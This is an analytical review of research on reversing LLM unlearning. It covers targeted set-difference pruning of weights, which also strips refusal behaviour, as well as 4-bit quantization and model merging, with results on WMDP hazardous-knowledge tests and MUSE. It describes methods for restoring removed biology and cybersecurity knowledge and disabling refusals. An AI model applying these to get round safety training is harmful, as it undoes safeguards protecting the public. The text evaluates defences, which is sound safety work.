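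Wei and colleagues computed the score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. Within each row of a weight matrix, they marked the top q% of weights for refusals and the top p% for ordinary instructions, then took the set difference

$$S(p,q)=S_{\text{refusal}}(q)\setminus S_{\text{ordinary}}(p).$$

These are the weights that matter a lot for refusals and not so much for ordinary instructions. (Wei and colleagues call single weights "neurons", and some later papers do the same, whereas Jain and colleagues deleted whole neurons.)

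Pruning about 3% of the weights in this way raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six standard language tasks changed little. A request counted as successful if the response contained none of the usual refusal phrases, so this rate measures how often the model stopped refusing, not how often it gave a correct and useful answer.

### A toy network with invented scores

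For unlearning, the same procedure uses forget-set text instead of refusals. Suppose a small network has unlearned that the invented novelist Orla Venn was born in Tarsk. The table gives, for six of the network's weights, the signed product of weight and gradient on a question about her birthplace, and the SNIP score on general text.

| Weight | Function | Product on the forget question | Score on general text |
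|---|---|---|---|
| A | Helps recall "Tarsk" | −0.30 | 0.02 |
| B | Produces noise when the name Venn appears | +0.90 | 0.01 |
| C | Passes the noise on to later layers | +0.60 | 0.03 |
| D | Handles grammar | −0.80 | 0.95 |
| E | Recalls facts about other novelists | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| F | Almost nothing | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Ignoring the signs, B, D and C have the three highest scores on the forget question. D and E have the two highest scores on general text, so the set difference is B and C. Zeroing both lowers the loss on the forget question by about 1.5, which makes the answer "Tarsk" much more likely.

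A holder who prunes the top four weights instead of the top three also deletes A. This removes part of the memory along with the noise, so the loss falls by only 1.2. Pruning too few weights would leave some of the noise in place.

The SNIP score discards the sign, so it can't distinguish a weight that stores a fact from one that blocks it. Which kind scores highest depends on the model. Before the unlearning, B produced no noise and C had none to pass on, so the procedure would have selected A and deleted the memory. After the unlearning, the noise dominates the loss, so the same procedure selects the weights responsible for it.

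The estimate is much cruder in a real network than these sums suggest because it treats each weight separately, even though the holder deletes millions at once.

### Pruning RMU, NPO and refusal training

Łucki and colleagues applied set-difference pruning to Zephyr-7B after three kinds of training. They used the published RMU model and trained an NPO model themselves. For comparison, they also trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), the technique that NPO adapts. Each DPO training pair contained two answers to a hazardous question, with a refusal as the preferred answer and the correct answer as the rejected one. This is ordinary safety training, which is not designed to remove the knowledge.

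The recovered shares in the table are calculated from the reported accuracies. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions and 42.6% on its cybersecurity questions.

| Questions | Training | Before pruning | After pruning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | RMU | 29.9% | 54.0% | 70% |
| Biology | NPO | 29.5% | 40.4% | 31% |
| Biology | DPO | 27.9% | 50.4% | 62% |
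| Cybersecurity | RMU | 27.7% | 41.8% | 95% |
| Cybersecurity | NPO | 32.7% | 33.1% | 4% |
| Cybersecurity | DPO | 33.5% | 33.6% | 1% |

For biology, pruning removed 0.9% of the weights from the RMU model, 2.0% from the NPO model and 2.4% from the DPO model. Guessing doesn't distort the recovered shares, because correcting for it would scale the loss and the gain by the same factor.

RMU's biology results look more like those for refusal training than those expected from removal. NPO held up better, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of "deep unlearning" in its resistance to their attacks. They also note that their NPO model had lost more general ability.

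Each accuracy is measured on 1,987 cybersecurity questions, so its standard error is about one percentage point. For RMU, an error of that size changes the recovered share by about seven percentage points. The gains of 0.4 points for NPO and 0.1 points for DPO are indistinguishable from zero.

Those two failures show that pruning can miss knowledge that is still in the weights, because the DPO model almost certainly had the knowledge. When Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned it on five examples from the forget set, its cybersecurity accuracy rose from 33.5% to 40.0%, and the NPO model also reached 40.0%. Five examples could hardly have taught either model the answers to so many questions.

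Pruning wasn't consistently better or worse than the other attacks. For RMU on biology, directional ablation recovered everything that unlearning had removed, while pruning recovered 70%. On cybersecurity, pruning gave the best RMU score, but beat fine-tuning by only 0.1 points.

Łucki and colleagues repeated the tests with the questions in Zephyr's chat format. The recovered shares for biology fell somewhat, to 65% for RMU, 25% for NPO and 54% for DPO. For cybersecurity, they were 87%, 10% and 8%, respectively. The three methods ranked in the same order as before for biology, and RMU's recovered share was still by far the highest for cybersecurity.

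Pruning also had little effect on general ability, as measured by MMLU. In the biology experiments, accuracy went from 57.1% to 56.5% for RMU, from 52.1% to 50.0% for NPO and from 49.7% to 50.4% for DPO. But Łucki and colleagues had also used MMLU to decide which weights to protect, so the stable scores are weaker evidence about other abilities, such as writing or holding a conversation.

### A second set of models

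Dang and colleagues pruned nine kinds of unlearned model and got quite different results for NPO. Their original model scored 64.5% on biology and 44.3% on cybersecurity, almost the same as the one in the previous experiment. They unlearned both subjects together in each model. The table covers RMU and two versions each of NPO and DPO, one penalizing changed predictions on retain-set text with KL divergence and the other with mean squared error (MSE). They chose which weights to prune using forget-set text on the same subject as the questions.

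| Method | Biology before and after | Recovered share | Cybersecurity before and after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0%, 57.7% | 81% | 28.6%, 40.6% | 76% |
| NPO with KL | 28.8%, 56.4% | 77% | 25.6%, 40.6% | 80% |
| NPO with MSE | 27.0%, 55.9% | 77% | 25.4%, 36.3% | 58% |
| DPO with KL | 29.1%, 53.9% | 70% | 25.1%, 35.3% | 53% |
| DPO with MSE | 28.0%, 55.1% | 74% | 23.9%, 37.4% | 66% |

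NPO's advantage over RMU on biology has almost disappeared, and on cybersecurity the KL version of NPO recovered slightly more than RMU. So the resistance Łucki and colleagues saw can't be a general property of the NPO loss.

One possible reason is that Dang and colleagues trained only three layers of the model, whichever method they used. An update confined to three layers may be easier to disable than one spread over the whole network. If so, the choice of layers to train may matter more than the choice of loss. But the experiments also differ in other ways. Łucki and colleagues trained NPO on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 had written from the forget documents, used a different retain penalty, and lowered the cybersecurity score less before any pruning. Separating these causes would require training one model on three layers and another on all layers with the same NPO loss, then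 pruning both.

Dang and colleagues designed an addition to these methods that adds small random noise to the retain-set activations during training. It makes unlearned models less likely to fail when a harmless question contains a forget-set word. Its effect on pruning was inconsistent. With the noise, biology accuracy after pruning fell from 57.7% to 56.8% for RMU but rose from 53.9% to 55.0% for DPO with KL.

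### What the deleted weights do

Łucki and colleagues describe the weights they prune in two incompatible ways. When describing their method, they say the procedure finds neurons that "only contribute to storing hazardous knowledge", but in their discussion they say the same neurons inhibit that knowledge. Dang and colleagues, who use the same procedure, say the pruned neurons contribute only to unlearning.

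The rise in accuracy rules out the explanation that the pruned weights mainly stored the answers, because deleting stored answers would make a model worse at the questions. The pruning procedure selects weights that strongly influence forget-set text. In the original model, which still uses its knowledge, many of those weights would store or retrieve it, but in an unlearned model many of them block it instead, as in the toy network.

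Dang and colleagues also ran a test that better separates the two accounts. They used only cybersecurity text to choose which weights to prune, then asked the biology questions. The RMU model's biology accuracy rose from 28.0% to 53.9%, close to the 57.7% they reached with biology text. Pruning weights that store cybersecurity facts could not have this effect, so the two subjects must at least partly share a blocking mechanism.

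How much they share varies. In the other direction, pruning with biology text raised the RMU model's cybersecurity accuracy from 28.6% to 35.5%, compared with 40.6% for cybersecurity text. The test also included RSV, a relative of RMU that shifts forget-set activations away from their original position by a random vector instead of towards a fixed random point. For RSV, cybersecurity text raised biology accuracy only from 27.8% to 37.2%, while biology text raised it to 57.8%. For NPO with KL, the two texts worked equally well on the cybersecurity questions (40.5% with biology text and 40.6% with cybersecurity text).

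Still, the deleted weights do not contribute only to unlearning. Pruning sets a weight to 0 instead of restoring its original value. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.48, pruning removes whatever the weight did before unlearning, along with the change. The set difference only ensures that this does little harm to performance on general text.

RMU may not have changed many of the deleted weights. The rule from Wei and colleagues selects weights within each row, so it can delete some in every layer, but RMU changes only three of Zephyr's 32 layers. If the deleted weights are spread evenly across the layers, about nine in ten of them are the same as in the original model, so δ is zero for them. Deleting them could still help if they carry noise from the changed layers towards the output, like weight C in the toy network. It could also damage the knowledge, which might be why pruning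 recovered less from RMU on biology than directional ablation did.

The block can consist of something other than noise. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (*Beyond forgetting*, 2026) shifted forget-set activations along a direction associated with truthful answers instead of a random one. Zephyr's average score on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, nearly as low as with a random direction (25.6%). On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the model chose the true answer 44.9% of the time, compared with 39.0%.

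TruthfulQA is unrelated to the forget set, so this kind of update also changes behaviour elsewhere. It might be harder to isolate with set-difference pruning, because some of the weights involved would score highly on general text and so would not be deleted. The side effect would also help check what pruning does, because if pruning restored the knowledge and removed the extra truthfulness at the same time, the deleted weights very probably carried the update.

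### How far to trust the recovered scores

An attacker has to choose how many weights to delete. Dang and colleagues used the test questions to make that choice, trying 25 combinations of cut-offs and reporting the one with the highest accuracy on WMDP. Łucki and colleagues do not report their cut-offs or how they chose them.

Luck in the search can explain only a small part of the biology results. With 1,273 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the best of 25 random results would typically be two standard errors, or about three points, above the average. The gains in the table above are between 25 and 30 points. Luck could fully explain some of the smallest gains, such as RSV's 1.7-point gain on cybersecurity after pruning with biology text.

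The search also relies on hundreds of questions with known answers, which a real attacker may not have. A few dozen might be enough to find reasonable cut-offs, though the scores would probably be lower.

The attacker also needs some text to compute the scores, but not the original weights. Łucki and colleagues list forget-set data as helpful but not necessary for pruning. The transfer from cybersecurity to biology supports this, since text on a different subject can be enough if it triggers the block. However, this evidence is limited because the model had unlearned both subjects. Neither experiment shows that completely harmless text would work.

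A harder problem is that some of the recovered accuracy may come from general biology knowledge and good guesses rather than restored hazardous knowledge. Once a hazardous term appears, an RMU model can't use even its harmless knowledge to rule out wrong options. Pruning restores its ability to process the question.

A reference model retrained without the hazardous material would show how much of the regained accuracy is general ability, but WMDP doesn't have one. Suppose that such a model would score 40% on the biology questions. Then about 10 of the 24.1 points that the RMU model regained in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues would be general ability, and about 14 would be knowledge that the unlearning was supposed to remove. Measured against that reference, the model would have recovered 14.0 of 24.4 points, or 57% instead of 70%.

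Multiple-choice scores are also weak evidence that a model can explain or apply what it knows. Łucki and colleagues counted the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer, even if the model would have refused or written nonsense. This is still a sensible way to test what the weights contain, since the right letter can't beat the others so consistently by chance.

They examined this gap for optimized inputs instead of pruning. They put 24 strings before the questions, had the RMU model continue from each question, and used the original model to measure how natural the text was. Up to an accuracy of about 40%, strings that gave higher accuracy also tended to give more natural text. Above that, the strings with the highest accuracy did not necessarily produce the most natural text, and fluent answers were often wrong and overconfident.

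Pruning changes the model itself, so its effects may differ from those of these strings. A pruned RMU model that picks the right option 54% of the time could write good answers, poor ones or gibberish, and finding out which requires testing its written answers.

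## Experiments with ordinary compression

Unlike targeted pruning, ordinary compression requires neither text that triggers the unlearning nor someone who wants the knowledge back. People compress models to save memory. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. If compression also reverses unlearning, users can recover forgotten material without trying to, and without knowing that a developer had removed it.

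### What rounding does to a small change

In the simplest kind of quantization, the rule for a block of weights stored at N bits each is

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where Δ is the step from one allowed value to the next. If the largest weight in the block is 0.8, the step is 0.8/8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8/128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits.

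| Weight | At 4 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.437 | 0.4 | 0.43750 |
| 0.441 | 0.4 | 0.44375 |
| 0.457 | 0.5 | 0.45625 |

Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.437 to 0.441. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.4 and the change is lost, but at 8 bits they remain different. A change from 0.437 to 0.457 would survive even at 4 bits, because it crosses the rounding boundary at 0.45.

A much smaller change can also move a weight across a boundary if the weight is already close to one, as when 0.449 becomes 0.451. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, the share that cross is the size of the change divided by the step. For a change of 0.004, 4% of weights cross at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits. Real unlearning updates appear to be smaller still. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that, after standard unlearning, over 99.9% of weights round to the same 4-bit value as before.

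### Unlearned news articles and novels

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how quantization affects unlearned models. (They are a different group from the designers of NPO.) They used MUSE, with one 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on the news articles and another on the Harry Potter novels. They tested six unlearning methods: gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, or with a KL penalty for changed predictions on the retain set. The four methods that use the retain set have some protection for utility.

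The table gives the scores of those four before and after 4-bit rounding. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much the model's words overlap with the correct ones when it continues a passage or answers a question.

| Model | News, passages | News, questions | Books, passages | Books, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4, 34.2 | 63.9, 54.4 | 99.8, 85.3 | 59.4, 36.8 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8, 18.5 | 33.1, 36.0 | 14.3, 13.6 | 28.9, 24.1 |
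| Gradient difference | 0.0, 25.0 | 28.9, 50.1 | 0.0, 17.9 | 2.9, 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 14.1, 33.8 | 27.1, 50.9 | 13.0, 75.6 | 15.1, 34.6 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.3, 33.2 | 46.1, 51.4 | 0.4, 66.0 | 13.4, 31.9 |
| NPO with KL | 16.6, 34.1 | 36.6, 53.7 | 12.4, 70.9 | 13.7, 34.2 |

Every unlearned model scored higher on every test, while the retrained reference model hardly changed, so the gains must have come from material still in the weights.

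Zhang and colleagues summarize the result as a rise in average retained knowledge from 21% to 83% for the methods with a utility constraint. The 83% depends on the baseline. In their example of gradient ascent with KL on the novels, retention rises from 13% to 89%. The 89% is measured against the rounded original model, which has also lost some of its memory. Measured against the original before rounding, retention is 76%. With this stricter baseline, average retention across all the 4-bit scores in the table is about 62%.

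Both percentages also treat a score of zero as complete forgetting, although the reference model, which never saw the forget set, scores well above zero. It is fairer to compare the unlearned model with the original and the reference after rounding all three. On news passages, the rounded NPO model with KL scores 34.1, the rounded original 34.2 and the rounded reference 18.5, so rounding brings back practically all of the original's extra memorization. The one clear exception is gradient difference on passages from the novels, where the model scores 17.9, not far above the reference model's 13.6. But the same model still answers questions about the novels almost as well as the rounded original.

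Rounding also repaired the side effects of unlearning. Gradient difference had lowered the score on questions about retained news from 55.2 to 34.2. Rounding the unlearned model raised it to 47.7, close to the rounded original model's 48.2.

Gradient ascent and NPO, used without any protection for utility, had reduced every memory score to zero, along with the retain-set score. After rounding, the gradient-ascent models stayed at zero, but the NPO model for news rose to 16.2 on passages, 25.4 on questions and 27.9 on the retain set.

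At 8 bits, most scores stayed close to those of the unrounded models. For gradient ascent with KL on news, the passage score went from 14.1 to 15.3 and the question score from 27.1 to 29.0. At 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, made little difference. The NPO model with KL scored 51.1 on news questions with GPTQ and 52.0 with AWQ, compared with 53.7 for simple rounding.

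The MUSE models had learned the texts in a short round of fine-tuning just before the unlearning. To test knowledge from general training, Zhang and colleagues also used RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. Rounding to 4 bits brought back some of this knowledge, but recovered less than half of the lost score in all three models. Gradient ascent lowered the question-answering score from 76.4 to 27.6, and rounding raised it to 49.3, recovering 44% of the loss. Rounding recovered only 16% after NPO, and 43% in a third model that had learned to reply that it didn't know.

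### Why the memory returns

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to small learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and unlearning methods keep it low to protect utility. The MUSE benchmark uses 0.00001 and TOFU uses rates as low as 0.0000005, whereas Llama 3 8B had a peak rate of 0.0003 in its original training. The retain penalty further limits how far the weights move. The original and unlearned models therefore round to nearly the same weights and behave similarly. This would explain why the unlearned models' scores after rounding cluster around those of the rounded original, and why 8-bit rounding, with its finer steps, leaves the unlearning in place.

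Rounding probably isn't the whole explanation. If unlearning raises each of 1,000 weights by 0.004, the total change is 4.0. With a rounding step of 0.1, about 40 of those weights cross a boundary and move by 0.1 each, which also adds up to 4.0. Rounding has concentrated the update in a few weights without shrinking its sum. In a purely linear model with billions of weights, most of the effect of unlearning would survive rounding.

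The MUSE model learned the novels in its original fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same as in the unlearning, and over the same number of passes through the data. If rounding simply erased small changes, it should also have erased much of the original model's memory of the novels. But that model still scores 85.3 on passages from them after rounding. The fine-tuning also covered the retain set, so its changes were probably larger, though perhaps not by enough to explain the difference.

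The missing part may be the error that rounding adds to all the other weights. In the example with 1,000 weights, rounding moves each weight by 0.025 on average, about six times as far as unlearning did, and in no particular direction. If unlearning works only within a narrow range of weights, an error of that size could push the model out of the range, while a memory that tolerates errors would survive. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, express this as an approximate bound:

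$$\text{FA}(\theta_q)\le\text{FA}(\theta)+\kappa\,\varepsilon.$$

FA is accuracy on the forget set, θ_q is the rounded weights θ, ε is the size of the rounding error, and κ measures how steeply the forget-set loss changes near θ. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gives a similar account and trains models so that the forget-set loss changes little around the final weights.

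One explanation suggests changing the weights more as a remedy, and the other suggests making the loss around them flatter. Most of the scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because both predict that a rounded unlearned model will resemble the rounded original.

### Pruning without a target

Unlike rounding, magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If unlearning moves one weight from 0.008 to 0.010 and another from 0.500 to 0.502, pruning deletes the first, including its original value of 0.008, and keeps the change to the second. Pruning can therefore undo unlearning only if the small weights carry much of the effect of δ and little of the memory. If δ were spread evenly across the weights, deleting a quarter of them would remove about a quarter of the changes.

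In the *TRACE* experiments, removing half of an unlearned model's weights seemed to undo part of the unlearning. The broadest study of compression after unlearning, *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024), found much less recovery. It applied 417 combinations of compression, unlearning and factual editing to language models, mainly Llama-3 8B. The pruning methods were Wanda and SparseGPT. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, measured on a small sample of text, and deletes the weights with the lowest products. It is closely related to magnitude pruning and uses no forget-set data. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones.

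The models were made to unlearn the biology and cybersecurity topics of WMDP, and the scores here are averages over the two subjects. A model unlearned with RMU and then pruned by 25% with Wanda scored 28.5%, where guessing gives 25%. The chat version of the same model scored 26.8%. With 4-bit AWQ quantization instead of pruning, the RMU model scored about 27% or 28%, whether unlearning or quantization came first. Compression could therefore have restored at most a few percentage points in these models.

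By contrast, Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's lost biology accuracy by deleting less than 1% of its weights with set-difference pruning. The comparison is rough because the base models differ, but it suggests that for RMU, which weights are pruned matters far more than how many.

Gradient difference was less robust. With AWQ, the model scored 24% on WMDP but no more than 42% on MMLU, so it had lost a lot of general ability. With Wanda, it scored at least 35% on WMDP and about 57% on MMLU. Pruning seems to have reversed some of the unlearning and some of the damage to general ability, although AWQ itself may have contributed to the low scores in the first test.

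Kolbeinsson and colleagues instead conclude that the order of the steps matters, because unlearning tends to work less well on a model that is already compressed. When they pruned with Wanda and then applied RMU, the WMDP score was 31.9%, about three points higher than in the reverse order.

Zhang and colleagues say their conclusions differ from this study's because it overlooked the preservation of utility. That objection is reasonable for the gradient-difference result with AWQ, but it doesn't fit RMU, which kept an MMLU score of about 56% after pruning. The type of quantization is also unlikely to explain the difference, since AWQ and simple rounding gave almost the same results on MUSE.

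The learning rate is a more plausible explanation for the results with gradient difference. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used 0.00005, five times the rate in the MUSE experiments, so their update was probably larger. They also used multiple-choice questions to test knowledge from general training, rather than testing recently memorized text.

RMU's response to rounding is still puzzling, because Zhang and colleagues found substantial recovery when they applied RMU to the novels. Rounding raised the passage score from 14.2 to 50.5 and the question score from 0.0 to 29.3. But their RMU model was already badly damaged before rounding, with a retain-set score of 0.0, which rounding raised to 41.8. An RMU model that still works may react quite differently to rounding.

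### Damage that rounding cannot repair

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied models that had gone through up to 100 unlearning requests in a row. They sort the results by whether the model also lost performance on the retain set, which they call catastrophic forgetting, and whether a short round of fine-tuning could restore the forgotten material.

Many models did badly on both the forget set and the retain set but recovered after fine-tuning. Quantization, adversarial prompts and examples placed in the prompt could not restore them. Xu and colleagues explain that these methods change the weights very little or not at all, so they cannot rebuild the model's internal representations. For quantization, the size of the change may matter less than its direction. Rounding to 4 bits can move most weights further than unlearning did, but unlike training, it does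 not adjust them to reduce a loss.

This is compatible with the MUSE results, where rounding worked best on models that had kept much of their utility and did not help those that gradient ascent had ruined. The NPO model for news and the RMU model for the novels are harder to explain, since both had fallen to zero on the retain set, yet rounding restored part of their ability. Xu and colleagues offer a possible reason. Small changes near a model's output can ruin its scores while the representations in earlier layers stay intact, so two models that both score zero may be damaged to very different degrees.

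If 4-bit rounding doesn't bring the forget set back, that doesn't prove the model has lost it, because a little fine-tuning may still restore it. Xu and colleagues saw such recovery even when they fine-tuned on unrelated data, though it was slower than with the forget set itself.

### Training an update to survive rounding

Based on their explanation, Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy, SURE, which makes the changes larger by raising the learning rate tenfold, to 0.0001. To limit the damage, SURE trains only the modules of the network, such as attention heads or feed-forward blocks, for which the gradient of the forgetting loss is largest. In the experiments on the novels, these were the top 1% or the top 10%.

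SURE worked well for memorized passages. After 4-bit rounding, gradient ascent with KL scored 16.4 on passages from the novels, compared with 75.6 without SURE, and NPO with retain training scored 0.0, compared with 66.0. SURE was less effective at removing knowledge of the content. NPO with KL scored 36.9 on questions after rounding, within 0.1 points of the rounded original model. The NPO model had scored 37.8 before rounding, so the larger learning rate had left most of this knowledge accessible even without rounding.

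With SURE, gradient difference also lowered the TruthfulQA score from 35.1 to 0.2 and the score on a trivia test from 6.7 to 0.0. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive to its settings, which makes the resulting model unstable. Training every module at the high rate was worse, and reduced the retain-set score to below 2 for three of the four methods.

Other researchers have since tried to get the same protection with fewer drawbacks. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Barros (2026) froze the model and put the whole update into LoRA adapters, so that the update would be large enough to survive quantization. On the MUSE novels, this raised the 4-bit utility score of NPO with retain training from 50.17 to 58.10. For gradient ascent with KL regularization, it moved the privacy leakage score from −25.68 to −5.86, where zero is ideal, and both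 memory scores stayed near zero.

Khan and Sohel also used LoRA, and found that 4-bit rounding did bring back forgotten TOFU answers. Forget-set accuracy rose from 2.8% to 26.2% for gradient ascent and from 0.8% to 15.1% for gradient difference. However, their main experiments simulated rounding the adapters' weights, with the base model already at 4 bits. When they merged the adapters into the model and converted it to a common 4-bit format, the forgotten answers did not return. The result therefore applies to people who compress the adapters separately.

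Their 8-bit results are hard to believe. Forget-set accuracy was exactly zero at 8 bits for every method, including an NPO model that had barely unlearned anything and scored 63.6% before rounding and 61.3% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights less than rounding to 4 bits, so it should not destroy accuracy that survives at 4 bits, and the simulation probably has a fault at 8 bits. The MUSE experiments better support their conclusion that 8-bit rounding is harmless.

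Khan and Sohel argue that no method can forget well, keep its utility and withstand 4-bit rounding at the same time. Their remedy adds simulated rounding to the training. It held forget-set accuracy at about 4% at both 16 and 4 bits, but the model was no longer useful, because its retain-set accuracy was also only about 4%, compared with 52% for gradient ascent.

The claim of a three-way conflict looks too strong, even given the paper's own results. The paper also tested SalUn, which updates only the most influential weights, at its published settings. In one of three runs, accuracy on the forget set stayed below 5% at every precision. Retain accuracy averaged 58% over the three runs. The successful run seems to have met all three conditions, but the other two failed, so the method is unreliable.

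Results on MUSE are more encouraging. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a question score of 28.8 on news after 4-bit rounding, up 9.4 points from before rounding. Some knowledge therefore came back, but the score stayed below the retrained reference model's 35.4 at the same precision. On passages from the novels, the method scored below 1 both before and after rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits on either MUSE or WMDP, though the model lost some utility at 4 bits. *QUAIL*, which adds a margin to the training loss so that the update survives rounding, also reports much less recovery.

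The people who designed these methods ran all of these tests. A method that trains against 4-bit rounding may also have learned to withstand only that operation, and wider resistance has to be tested separately.

### Recovery by accident

Kolbeinsson and colleagues call compression "nearly universal" in the deployment of language models but give no figures. Deployment includes both companies that run a model on their own servers and users who download one, so a count of how often people share open models in compressed form would be more useful here.

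If an unlearned model resembles those in the MUSE experiments, an ordinary user who rounds its weights to 4 bits gets back much of the removed text and would have little reason to notice. The compressed model may even seem better than the published one, because rounding also undoes some of the harm that unlearning did to other abilities.

Developers can make the same mistake of testing only the uncompressed model. Khan and Sohel describe a regulator who examines a model at 16 bits while the company serves it at 4 bits, so the regulator never tests the version people use. Zhang and colleagues imagine a copyright holder who downloads a model after the developer has unlearned their work, compresses it, and finds the work still there. The developer could have found this out first by rerunning the forget-set tests on a 4-bit copy, which takes no training.

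Accidental recovery of hazardous knowledge looks less likely on present evidence. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed RMU models at settings a normal user might choose, the models stayed within a few points of chance on WMDP. Someone who only wants a smaller model probably won't recover that knowledge, though someone trying to recover it has better tools than quantization.

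## Experiments and indirect evidence on model merging

People merge published models, as they compress them, for ordinary reasons, usually to combine the skills of several fine-tuned versions. If one of those versions underwent unlearning, the merge also weakens its unlearning update. A literature search found no experiment that merges an unlearned text-only language model with fine-tuned models that kept the knowledge. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes mostly from image models and research on knowledge that models lose by accident.

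### What averaging leaves of the update

Linear averaging takes the mean of each weight across the models. Suppose k models all started from the original weights θ₀. One of them then went through unlearning, and the others went through ordinary fine-tuning, with changes σ₂ to σ_k. Their average is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\frac{\delta}{k}+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=2}^{k}\sigma_i.$$

A merge of five models therefore contains only a fifth of δ.

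Other recipes dilute δ less. Task arithmetic adds up all the changes and multiplies the sum by λ, so the merge contains λδ however many models go into it. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of eight merging methods, reports that task arithmetic typically needs a larger coefficient than averaging to perform well on the merged skills. Tuning λ for those skills would then keep more of δ than averaging does.

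Halving δ may not halve its effect on the answers. Suppose a toy model answers the question about Orla Venn's birthplace with whichever place has the higher score. London always scores 1.0, and Tarsk, the correct answer, scores 3.0 before unlearning. A mild unlearning run lowers the Tarsk score by 2.5, and a strong run lowers it by 5.0. The other models in the merge answer correctly, and the Tarsk score changes in proportion to δ.

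| Models in the merge | Share of δ left | Tarsk score, mild run | Tarsk score, strong run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 (answers London) | −2.0 (answers London) |
| 2 | 50% | 1.75 (answers Tarsk) | 0.5 (answers London) |
| 3 | 33% | 2.17 (answers Tarsk) | 1.33 (answers Tarsk) |

Both unlearned models give the same wrong answer before merging. The strong run's unlearning survives a merge of two models because it pushed the score much further than needed. Interactions between layers could change this result. If the block depends on the product of changes in two layers, halving both changes leaves only a quarter of that product, and even the strong run's unlearning fails in a merge of two.

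### How trimming can remove a small update

TIES-Merging tries to stop models from cancelling out each other's changes. It starts from each model's difference from a shared base and has three steps:

1. Trim: in each model's difference, set everything except the largest changes to zero.
2. Settle signs: for each weight, choose plus or minus, whichever has the larger total across the models.
3. Combine: average the remaining changes that have the chosen sign, and ignore the other models for that weight.

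*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) describes TIES as favouring large weight changes. Its trimming step could therefore remove a small δ, but only if the same model also contains larger changes, because trimming ranks each model's changes separately.

In the next example, an unlearned model differs from the public base through chat training as well as unlearning. The numbers are changes from the base in thousandths, and trimming keeps the two largest of each model's four changes.

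| Weight | Unlearned model | Part due to δ | Sibling | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | 0 | +6 | +7 | +7 |
| 2 | +5 | 0 | −7 | −1 | −7 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

The plain average keeps half of δ, while TIES removes all of it. Without the chat training, the unlearned model would differ from the base only in weights 3 and 4. TIES would then keep both changes at full size, since no other model changed those weights, and would preserve more of δ than averaging does. So the effect of TIES depends on how else the unlearned model was changed.

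A real δ changes far more weights than this, and chat training will also have changed some of them a lot. Trimming would keep δ at those weights, so it would rarely remove all of δ. DARE, another merging method, drops changes at random, regardless of size, and scales up the rest. On average, it would preserve δ up to the merging coefficient.

### Mixing an unlearned image model with its original

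The closest thing to a direct test is *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025), in which researchers trained the image model CLIP to stop recognising one kind of picture, such as the small airplane photos in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The forgetting damaged CLIP's general ability, so they trained it briefly on pictures it should retain and then mixed its weights with the original model's.

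They also varied the mixing proportions. Their formula applies the mixing coefficient to the unlearned model, but the scores only make sense if the coefficient is the original model's share, and the table uses that interpretation.

| Share of the original | Forgotten class | Other CIFAR-10 classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 42.7% | 22.4% |
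| 65% | 8.8% | 63.2% | 41.2% |
| 70% | 12.8% | 66.7% | 43.5% |
| 90% | 68.8% | 78.7% | 60.5% |
| Original model | 69.2% | 64.4% | 62.3% |

With ten classes, guessing would score about 10%. Accuracy on the forgotten class is still near that level when 30% of δ remains, but has almost fully recovered when 10% remains. ImageNet accuracy rises much more steadily as δ is reduced. If fine-tuned siblings behaved like the original model on airplanes, an equal merge of two or three models would leave the class forgotten, and restoring it would take somewhere between four and ten.

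These numbers probably don't carry over to language models. The CLIP model was badly damaged before the mixing, with ImageNet accuracy of about 1% even after 10% of the original model was mixed back in. This is a more extreme version of the strong run in the toy example. Language-model developers who use a retain penalty usually stop well before such damage, and mixing in less of the original may be enough to bring back what their models forgot.

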